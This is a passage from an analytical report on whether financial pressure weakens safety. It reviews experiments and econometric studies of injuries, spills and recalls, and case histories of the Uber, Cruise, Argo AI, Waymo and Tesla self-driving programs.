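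The result in the paper's title comes from an unplanned further analysis, in which the rival's last move was the best predictor. If a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival in the same round multiplied the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8, enough to turn an even chance into 65%. In the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

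Being behind mattered less. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind, which would turn an even chance into 57%. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The title is therefore too strong. The data fit "people copy their rivals" better than "people who fall behind cut corners", and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating either association as causal.

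Older experiments on contests add some support for the idea. According to one review of them, people often take larger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the details of the contest matter a lot. Few experiments have studied races like this one, where risky moves speed a player up but also build up danger.

The AI-race experiment can't show how much competition itself adds, because every player had a rival. It also can't show the effect of running short of money, because no player did. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry about AI developers is mostly that other people will be hurt. Players might have been more or less careful with a stranger's earnings than with their own.

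### From two pounds to a boardroom

Players in the race experiment received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. An executive deciding on a release may have a fortune and a career at stake, which strengthens both the temptation to ship and the fear of an accident. They also have weeks to think, and lawyers and engineers to consult. An experiment with small stakes can reveal a habit, such as copying a rival's risky move, but it is a poor guide to how often a board would act on that habit.

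Experience may make people less likely to honour sunk costs, but the evidence is mixed. One study that Roth and colleagues review found no sunk-cost effect in people who knew the kind of decision well, and another found that accountants and business students decided better than psychology students. But bank employees trained in economic decisions still made the mistake in a question about a holiday. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics did no better than those who hadn't.

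Evidence from inside companies is scarcer. Dunegan tested two of Staw's proposed remedies in a working organisation. He found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones, but none for reducing the risk that the project would fail. A developer could apply the first remedy by keeping the person who championed a product out of the decision to release it. That should help if the champion's pride is the problem, but the new decision-maker would have no more money to work with.

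An experiment closer to the developer's problem would give some players enough cash for six rounds and others enough for twenty. All players would have the same product and rival. Each would choose when to release, and every failure after release would cost other participants money. If the players with less cash released earlier and did more harm, the shortage of money would be the reason.

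## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety in other industries

Economists' studies of other industries are the best available test of whether financial trouble makes companies less safe, though none covers AI. Many rely on a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event, such as a change in tax law, gives money to some companies but not to similar ones, much as if a researcher had chosen them at random. If injuries then fall at the companies that got the money but not at the others, the money is the likely cause.

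### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries were linked to debt in the previous two years but not to future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

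Companies with more cash had safer workplaces. But that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so it probably came from some other difference between the companies.

Companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for changes in cash that companies had not chosen. They found three:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. Companies without foreign profits gained nothing.
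- In late 2007, credit markets froze. Companies whose loans happened to fall due within a year suffered more than companies with longer loans.
- Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 to more than $130 a barrel, and it then fell back into the $40s. These swings changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash. To compare the cases, Cohn and Wardlaw scaled the results to a one-standard-deviation rise in yearly cash flow, or about 15% of a company's assets. Injuries would fall by 8.7% based on the tax holiday, 11.9% based on the credit crisis and 8.4% based on the oil price. (They call these percentage points in their introduction, but the figures are percentages of the average injury rate.) The average workplace had 4.1 injuries a year per 100 workers, so a 10% fall would bring the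 rate to about 3.7.

The scaling makes the effects look larger than any that occurred. The tax holiday was worth about 4% of a typical affected company's assets, and injuries fell by an estimated 2.4%.

Cohn and Wardlaw point out several other weaknesses. In the credit crisis, the companies with loans falling due differed from the comparison group in industry and other ways, and the two groups' injury rates were already following different trends. The oil comparison included only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. Companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so nobody could check directly whether cash changed that spending. Still, the three events affected almost unrelated sets of companies, and a rival explanation would have to account for all three events.

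Safety work is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Tests for rare failures in AI systems are easy to cut for the same reason, since a manager who cancels them sees the savings at once and may never see the failures they would have caught.

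Some results in this field look too large for cash alone to explain. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) compares workplaces in states that changed their company taxes with workplaces elsewhere. Injuries rose by 6% after a tax increase, or by 9.4% when the comparison was with workplaces in counties just across the state border. But the average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points. A company with yearly profits of 10% of its assets (an invented figure) would pay an extra 0.08% of its assets in tax, which should raise injuries by less than 0.1% at the rates Cohn and Wardlaw found. Tax cuts did not produce a similar fall in injuries. Either the tax increases affected injuries through something besides cash, or the estimate is too high.

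### Recalls and spills

Workers can at least ask for higher wages to do a dangerous job, but customers and neighbours have less say over the risks they face. The people an unreliable AI system would harm are more like those customers and neighbours.

*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The tests included two outside shocks that cut an industry's cash flow. Companies with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. Recalls are useful evidence because they usually mean that a faulty product reached customers.

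Financial pressure can also affect a company's willingness to admit a fault, which a recall requires. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers with debt coming due delayed their safety recalls. The regulator didn't schedule its investigations around those debts, so their timing can't explain the delay. A late recall resembles an early release because in both cases managers put off a cost and leave other people exposed to a fault.

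Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, matched company accounts with reports of oil and chemical spills in the United States between 1990 and 2012. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow was associated with about 2% fewer spills in the same year and about 3% fewer in the next. Spills caused by operator error depended mostly on the current year's cash flow, while those caused by equipment failure depended on the previous year's. This pattern makes sense if overworked or badly trained staff soon make mistakes but neglected machines take time to break.

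Cohn and Deryugina reused the tax holiday and the credit crisis, and found much larger effects. In the second and third years after the crisis began, companies with a lot of debt falling due had 0.025 to 0.036 more spills a year than similar companies, a difference equal to 23% to 33% of the average of 0.11. The tax holiday reduced spills by a similar number, but the companies that benefited from it already had more than twice the average number of spills, so the reduction was only about 12% of their rate. The reduction was also not statistically significant when the comparison companies had to come from the same industry, though it was significant again in a less demanding version of that test.

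In both cases the full effect took more than a year to appear. If AI testing works the same way, a developer that cuts it could have a clean record for some time afterwards.

Spills also became more common when business was good. An extra percentage point of US economic growth was associated with about 15 more spills that year and 29 more the next, out of roughly 900 a year. Companies whose sales grew faster also had more spills. If a shortage of cash were the only problem, booms should have made companies safer.

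### Why a higher price makes a mine more dangerous

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study first published in 2022, explain this puzzle using American metal mines. They begin with a model in which a mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximize

*pq* − *κA*(*q*, *T*(*q*), *E*) − *RE*

*p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, and *κ* is what each accident costs the company. *T* is safety training, and *R* is the cost of financing each unit of equipment. Miners can't dig during training, so more output means less training.

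In the model, when the price of the metal rises, the mine digs faster and trains less, and both changes cause accidents. But the mine also has more money and can borrow more cheaply, so it buys more safety equipment, which prevents accidents. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger. If the mine receives cash while the price stays the same, it buys more safety equipment but has no reason to dig faster or cut training, so accidents fall.

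The *opportunity cost of safety* is the output or revenue a company gives up when it uses people, time or machines for safety work. A higher metal price raises this cost, but a gift of cash does not.

Metal mines are a good place to test this because world markets set the price. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium and the price fell everywhere, whatever any American mine was doing. Charles and colleagues followed mines producing 16 metals from 1983 to 2015. After a mine's own metal rose in price by 1%, these changes followed in the next quarter:

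- The mine employed 0.23% more workers, who together worked 0.33% more hours.
- Injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%.

Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price. Metal prices move a lot, and a 50% rise would mean about 6% more injuries per worker.

Managers probably made different choices when the price was high. The injury figure already accounts for the longer hours, and hiring doesn't fully explain the increase, because injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Miners' feeling safer reporting injuries when jobs were plentiful doesn't fully explain it either, since severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, as one would expect if prices were the cause. The violations came from routine inspections that don't depend on accidents, and they included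 more cases in which the inspector blamed serious negligence by the company.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of cash from that of opportunity cost. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises, the company has more cash to spend at the gold mine, but an hour of digging for gold is worth no more than before. When the price of the metals produced by a mine's sister mines rose by 1%, its injury rate fell by 0.021%. In the same group of mines, a 1% rise in the price of the mine's own metal still raised injuries by about 0.12%.

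The result was much the same when the sister mines were in other counties, so it probably wasn't caused by the company moving workers between its mines. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't mine had no effect.

Charles and colleagues couldn't see how much of the money from silver reached the gold mine, so their comparison shows the direction of the cash effect better than its size. The 0.12% is also a net figure, which already reflects the injuries prevented by the extra cash from the higher price. For both reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that opportunity cost matters six times as much as cash.

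In a further test, a mine's own price had about twice as large an effect on injuries if the mine belonged to a company with several mines. A company's only mine has fewer other sources of money, so the cash from a higher price should do more for its safety and offset more of the danger. The result fits the model, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Ample money and strong demand therefore have opposite effects on safety, even though both are good for the company. If somebody gave Osier another $24 million without conditions, its runway would double to two years, and its engineers could finish even if they needed fifteen months. If hospitals instead doubled their offer from $10 to $20 a scan, Osier would forgo $2 million of revenue for each month of delay, up from $1 million, and the waiting cost would rise from $2.5 million to $3.5 million. In the release model, Osier's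 failure rate at release would then be 40% higher.

AI developers often get more cash and stronger demand at the same time, because investors put in the most money when they expect strong demand. A large funding round is therefore poor evidence that a developer is under less pressure. The closest equivalent to a sister mine would be the advertising business of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. A good year for that business provides cash without making a robotaxi ride more valuable.

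Cohn and Deryugina explain accidents during growth differently. In their model, a company divides scarce money between new business and safety, and would pay for both if it had enough cash. In the mining model, the company divides working hours between the two, and extra cash doesn't free more hours. Both explanations could apply to an AI developer. Osier can buy more test scans if it has the money. But if only four engineers understand the software well enough to find its faults, serving a new hospital leaves them less time for testing.

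Car factories show a similar pattern. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* links seven years of North American production data to recalls. Factories running closer to full capacity had more recalls for manufacturing faults. A busy factory is usually earning money, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to explain the extra recalls.

### Airlines, earnings targets and new owners

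Some of the earlier evidence comes from airlines. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, Rose (1990) and Dionne and colleagues (1997) both found that serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower operating margins, meaning less profit on each dollar of sales. Dionne and colleagues also found some effect of debt, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. This fits the theory that debt tempts owners to gamble, since owners in that position have little left to lose. However, serious crashes are rare and there are few airlines, so these studies have less data than studies of injury records. A later study by Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and ran late more often. Mishandled bags are much more common than crashes and therefore easier to study, but they are weaker evidence about safety.

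A company can also be under pressure when it has plenty of cash. According to Charles and colleagues, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that barely met stock-market analysts' earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Presumably some managers sped up production to meet the forecast. If the poorest companies had the most injuries, those that missed their forecasts should have had higher rates than those that barely met them. A promised launch date could have a similar effect on a rich AI developer.

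Evidence from private equity buyouts supports the same conclusion. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies, even though these purchases are usually financed with a lot of debt, which should make injuries more common. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* reports their explanation that a private company no longer has to please the stock market every quarter and can concentrate on running its operations well. Better management alone might also explain the improvement. Private equity firms usually plan to sell within several years, so they can wait longer for results than the stock market does, but not indefinitely.

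One study contradicts the link between debt and danger. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the study used a small sample and didn't compare the same companies over time. They add that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. This last objection is fair in principle, but in the metal mines violations and injuries rose together. Debt may also make managers run a more disciplined business, as the economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986. The later studies deserve more weight because they have better data, though they don't prove that debt is always harmful.

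### What more cash can do to a weak product

Drug development is a closer parallel to an AI release, because managers must repeatedly decide whether a product is ready for the next stage. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their drugs had worse results and were less likely to win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves.

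Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers with only one promising drug don't want to abandon it, and cash lets them continue. An established company with ten candidates can drop a bad one without anyone losing their job. So more money could make a single-product AI developer less likely to admit that its system doesn't work. But a drug that moves to the second phase gets more testing, and a regulator still has to approve it before it can be sold. The study is therefore better evidence that cash prolongs weak projects than that it leads companies to sell unsafe products.

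In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), Pagell and colleagues studied whether safety helps organizations survive, using data on more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with safer workplaces generally had lower odds of surviving and didn't last as long. Organizations that otherwise had the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe.

If the same is true of AI, financial pressure could make an industry less safe without any manager deciding to cut corners, because the careful companies would close first. But Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in its value the following year, so investors may eventually penalize unsafe companies. Neither result proves causation. Working staff hard may both cause injuries and help an organization survive, and bad management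 may both cause injuries and lower a company's value.

### How far the results apply to release decisions

| Study | What changed | What happened | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Cash flow up by one standard deviation | 8.4% to 11.9% fewer injuries | Scaled up from smaller changes |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt up by one standard deviation | 5.6% more injuries | Companies choose their debt |
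| Kini and colleagues | More debt | More frequent and severe recalls | Companies influence when recalls happen |
| Cohn and Deryugina | A lot of debt due in the 2007 crisis | 23% to 33% more spills, after a delay | Spills are rare, so estimates are imprecise |
| Charles and colleagues | Mine's own metal up 1% in price | 0.15% more injuries per worker | Combines the effects of cash and demand |
| Charles and colleagues | Sister mines' metals up 1% in price | 0.021% fewer injuries per worker | Amount of cash transferred is unknown |
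| Rose; Dionne and colleagues | Lower airline profit margins | More serious accidents | Few airlines and few accidents |
| Caskey and Ozel | Earnings that barely met forecasts | More injuries | Companies are not in this group by chance |
| Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw | Private equity buyout | Fewer injuries | New owners change more than the finances |
| Filer and Golbe | More debt | Fewer safety violations | Small sample |
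| Guedj and Scharfstein | More cash at young drug companies | More weak drugs advanced | Led to more testing, not sales |
| Pagell and colleagues | Safer workplaces | Shorter survival | Safe and unsafe organizations differ in other ways |

These studies are strong evidence that money affects safety, but most of them measure how carefully a company runs an existing operation. A mine manager can skip one training session without head office noticing. Releasing an AI system is a larger and more visible decision, and engineers, lawyers and directors may all have a chance to object. The late recalls in Xie's study are a better match because they involve timing. A study of recalled AI medical devices, which belongs with the evidence from medical AI, is closer still.

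A mine also earns money while it digs, whereas a developer earns nothing from a higher price until it releases its product. Strong demand immediately raises the developer's cost of waiting, but brings in cash before release only if investors advance it. The harmful effect found in mining may therefore be stronger for AI developers before release, and the helpful effect may depend on their investors. After release, a developer is much more like a mine, because it has to divide its engineers and computers between serving customers and making the system safer.

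Mine safety got worse when prices rose, even though government inspectors visit mines routinely and the law requires mines to report injuries. Developers of most AI products face weaker checks, so financial pressure could have a greater effect on safety. Weaker checks also leave researchers with fewer records to test whether it does.

The size of the effects is the hardest part of these studies to apply to developers. A 10% increase in failures is a loss of only about 0.04 nines of reliability, and an increase of a third is a loss of about 0.12. A developer deciding whether to ship at 99% or wait for 99.9% is considering a difference of one whole nine, which is many times larger. These studies don't show that ordinary financial pressure leads companies to give up that much reliability.

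Most of the companies in these studies were in no immediate danger of closing. Cohn and Wardlaw found that the tax holiday and the oil-price swings had stronger effects at companies with more debt, and Dionne and colleagues found that debt mattered only at airlines already deep in financial trouble. The pressure on a start-up with three months of cash left could be much greater than these averages suggest.

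## Case histories of self-driving car companies

Ordinary financial pressure seems to have modest effects on safety, but developers of self-driving cars have faced much greater pressure. Five American developers worked on the same problem in the same years with very different sources of funding, and none met the goal listed in the third column.

| Developer | Main source of money | Early public goal | Who dealt with the remaining failures | Result |
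|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A loss-making parent company | Driverless service by the end of 2018 | Safety drivers | A death in testing; sold in 2020 |
| Cruise | General Motors | $1 billion in revenue in 2025 | Remote staff | Lost its California permit in 2023; robotaxis ended in 2024 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Service by 2021 | Safety drivers on public rides | Closed in 2022 |
| Waymo | Alphabet, joined by outside investors from 2020 | 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | Safety drivers, then remote staff | Runs in 15 cities, but not on freeways |
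| Tesla | Sales of cars and software | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Customers, then company monitors | Driverless in seven cities |

### Uber's fear of cancellation

Uber hoped that self-driving cars would free it from paying drivers. It spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 on self-driving cars and smaller projects such as flying cars, according to figures from its stock-market filing published in Carrier Management (2019). In 2017, this spending accounted for roughly a tenth of Uber's operating loss of about $4 billion. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018 and was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

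Uber's self-driving cars were far from ready in March 2018. They were struggling to reach an average of 13 miles between human takeovers, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Autofile. Waymo's test cars in California averaged nearly 5,600 miles. Companies count takeovers differently and drive on different streets, but at face value Uber was more than two and a half nines behind Waymo.

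Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit in 2018. They said leaders feared that the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and wanted to impress him with a smooth ride that spring. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They cited safety, because a car that brakes suddenly for a shadow can cause a crash behind it, but the change also made the ride smoother.

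That autumn, Uber cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The second person had used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more cars, and that a new tablet made recording simple enough for the driver to do alone. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise put two people in each test car.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

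- The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of where she had been. It also had no way to expect that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. By design, it then held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm.
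- After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the engineers had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften one.
- The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to it. Uber's unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The investigators also blamed Arizona's weak oversight, but they didn't mention money in their statement of causes.

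The missing safeguards were cheap, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for their absence. Uber had switched off the Volvo's standard emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. It employed 254 drivers in Tempe, and doubling that number at an assumed $60,000 a year each would have cost $15 million, about 3% of the unit's spending in 2018. The unit was short of time, because its leaders wanted more miles and a smoother ride before Khosrowshahi decided its future. Using one driver per car gave them the miles without more hiring.

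Some people in the unit had objected. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager had warned executives about safety days before the crash. Uber stopped testing for nine months, then resumed with two people in each car, a 25 mph speed limit and Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

Uber's self-driving unit still attracted investors after Herzberg's death. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $1 billion into the unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But in December 2020, Uber handed the unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in the company in return for a 26% stake, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the death. The safety driver pleaded guilty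 to endangerment in 2023.

### Cruise's growth targets

Cruise had a much richer parent in General Motors, which bought it in 2016 and put in more than $10 billion over the next eight years, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024). GM earned about $10 billion in 2023 alone, so Cruise was in no danger of running out of money that year. But Cruise had publicly promised $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and a former insider told Mathews that its internal goal for 2023 was $150 million.

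Cruise had 70 robotaxis on the road in San Francisco at the end of 2022. If each gave 20 rides a day at $15 a ride (invented figures), the fleet would earn about $8 million a year, so Cruise would have needed roughly twenty times as many cars to reach its $150 million revenue goal. To grow that much without having more failures each week, it would have had to cut failures per ride about twentyfold, or add 1.3 nines of reliability, in a year. According to Karpathy, Tesla took five years to add two or three nines.

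People inside Cruise disagreed about whether the cars were ready. Some former employees told Mathews that the cars froze at intersections and couldn't see objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch and had shrunk or stopped the fleet after even small problems. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, brought up drunk-driving deaths at almost every staff meeting, and *The Enemy of Good* makes much the same case for hurrying. One employee recalled a constant undertone that GM was watching and that Waymo was better. That recollection mixes financial pressure with rivalry, which the employee probably couldn't have separated.

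On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The software classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A slower company might not have found this fault either. In a recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such crash over that distance. Testing with safety drivers might never have revealed the fault, since a person would have stopped the car after the first impact. That supports the view that some faults appear only without a driver, but a safety driver would also have kept the car from dragging the woman.

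Cruise employees learned about the dragging early on the morning after the crash, but Vogt and the head of communications left it out of the press statement. At meetings with regulators, staff played a video without explaining what it showed, and internet problems interrupted the video at all but one meeting. Vogt and the chief operating officer rejected suggestions to ground the fleet and closed the crisis room by the following evening.

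The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found no intention to deceive, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The U.S. Attorney's Office went further and charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution. The prosecutors' version deserves more weight because Cruise admitted the charge and had itself chosen the law firm.

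Cruise also paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, according to CarPro, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties together equaled about seven hours of GM's losses on Cruise in 2023, which were about $2.7 billion for the year. A settlement with the injured woman cost another $8 million to $12 million. California imposed a far greater penalty on 24 October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permit hours after GM's chief executive had told analysts about expansion plans. Cruise then halted all driving, Vogt resigned, and GM dismissed about 900 people.

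Cruise's new safety chief could veto any step of a relaunch, but GM had cut Cruise's budget by $1 billion. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing the time and money they still needed and the growing competition. It moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars. GM could have afforded to continue, so having a rich backer doesn't guarantee a developer enough time to finish.

### Argo AI's closure

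Argo AI's backers lost patience and left before a launch. Ford committed $1 billion to the company in 2017, to be paid over five years. In 2020 Volkswagen added $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion. Ford had expected to bring the technology to market by 2021.

By 2022, Argo was giving public rides in Miami and Austin with safety drivers. That May, it began running some cars in both cities with nobody at the wheel, but only for its own employees. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October, after it had failed to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and told investors that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

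Argo's backers lost patience with the expense of closing the last reliability gap, but they stopped the project instead of putting unfinished cars into wide service. Argo had removed the safety drivers five months before the closure, possibly to impress investors, but it kept the experiment small and used its own staff as passengers.

Ford moved many of the engineers to driver assistance, as GM later did with Cruise's. Both companies gave up on reaching the remaining nines of reliability and chose a product that required fewer. This can be an attractive alternative to a dangerous launch for a carmaker, but a start-up with no cars to sell has less to fall back on.

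### Waymo's patient owner

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and paid for nearly all of it for eleven years. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's losses, but the group of experimental businesses that includes Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024. Alphabet still made a profit of about $100 billion that year.

Waymo missed its targets too. It had said it would open a driverless service to the public in 2018, and it met that date only by launching a service with safety drivers at the wheel that December. It did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. It also remains far from the million daily trips in its Jaguar announcement, with about 400,000 rides a *week* in February 2026.

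In November 2022, weeks after Argo closed, the investment fund TCI, an Alphabet shareholder, wrote to the company that Waymo's losses were unjustified and should fall dramatically. Waymo cut some staff in early 2023 but carried on. TCI could not force a change because Alphabet's two founders control just over half of its votes. Waymo's continued funding therefore depended on the founders' control as well as on Alphabet's wealth.

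Outside investors have joined Alphabet in funding Waymo since 2020, with rounds of about $3 billion that year, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. The last round valued Waymo at $126 billion. At an assumed $20 a ride, its revenue was then about $416 million a year, so the new investors were paying mainly for expected growth. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November, based on the number in its latest recalls.

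California's freeway ban followed incidents in which three Waymo cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault before it filed.

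NHTSA's inquiry into the school-bus fix covers nearly 3,000 cars. Federal agencies are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

Funding from investors willing to wait evidently didn't prevent these faults. A fleet 50% larger should have more of them, and Waymo's crash record is still far better than that of human drivers. But its reputation for caution comes mostly from the years when it grew slowly on Alphabet's money. Its behaviour since 2024, with new investors and stronger rivals, should be judged separately, and the freeway incidents count against it.

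### Tesla's paying customers

Tesla charged customers for self-driving while it was still working to make the software reliable. It began selling the option in October 2016, years before the software could drive alone. The early sales helped because Tesla was soon short of cash. Elon Musk, its chief executive, later said that the company had come within about a month of bankruptcy at some point between 2017 and 2019. In April 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis within about a year.

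A developer that sells supervised software already earns revenue, so it loses less by waiting to release a driverless version. Under the release model, such a developer should wait longer. Tesla did wait, giving no driverless rides to the public until 2026. The danger came instead from the supervised product, because buyers could easily believe that it needed less supervision than it did.

In 2024 NHTSA ended a long inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot killed a young woman while looking for his dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages was $243 million, most of it punitive. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's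 finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers.

The jury's award is more than a hundred times Cruise's three official penalties combined. Awards like that would greatly increase the share of harm a developer pays for. But this one came more than six years after the crash, a long time for managers with a launch date a few months away.

Musk also has a personal reason to expand. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million subscriptions to the supervised software. The product targets do not include a safety record. Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026, so it would need about 770 times as many to reach a million. Expanding that much without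 increasing the total number of failures would take 2.9 more nines of reliability.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each to monitor the road. Tesla first carried customers without a monitor in January 2026. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with such rides, after about three months with no new cities, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report. All seven cities are in Texas or Florida, where the rules are looser than in most other states.

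### Whether the larger fleet learned faster

Deploying supervised software to customers gave Tesla far more miles to learn from than Waymo had, but Tesla put driverless cars on the road more than five years after Waymo did. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles with safety drivers before it took that step, according to Mathews. Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with the supervised software by the end of 2025, so Tesla needed about 350 times as many supervised miles.

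The comparison looks better for Tesla if each company is timed from its own start. Waymo took almost twelve years from the start of its project to offer driverless rides to the public, while Tesla took a little over nine from its 2016 announcement. But starting later gave Tesla better computer chips and much better machine learning methods, so its shorter time isn't clear evidence that it learned more from its fleet.

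Tesla has grown faster since removing its monitors. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September, about seven months after the first such rides. Waymo took more than two years to cover a million driverless miles. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari couldn't tell whether that included supervised driving or testing.

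Fast growth doesn't show that the cars are reliable. At a million miles, Tesla was still short of the 1.6 million crash-free miles it would need to show a human-level crash rate. Musk himself wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data, which Tesla's customers had not yet driven when the first monitors left the cars. (A few cars in one city are an easier problem than the one he was describing.)

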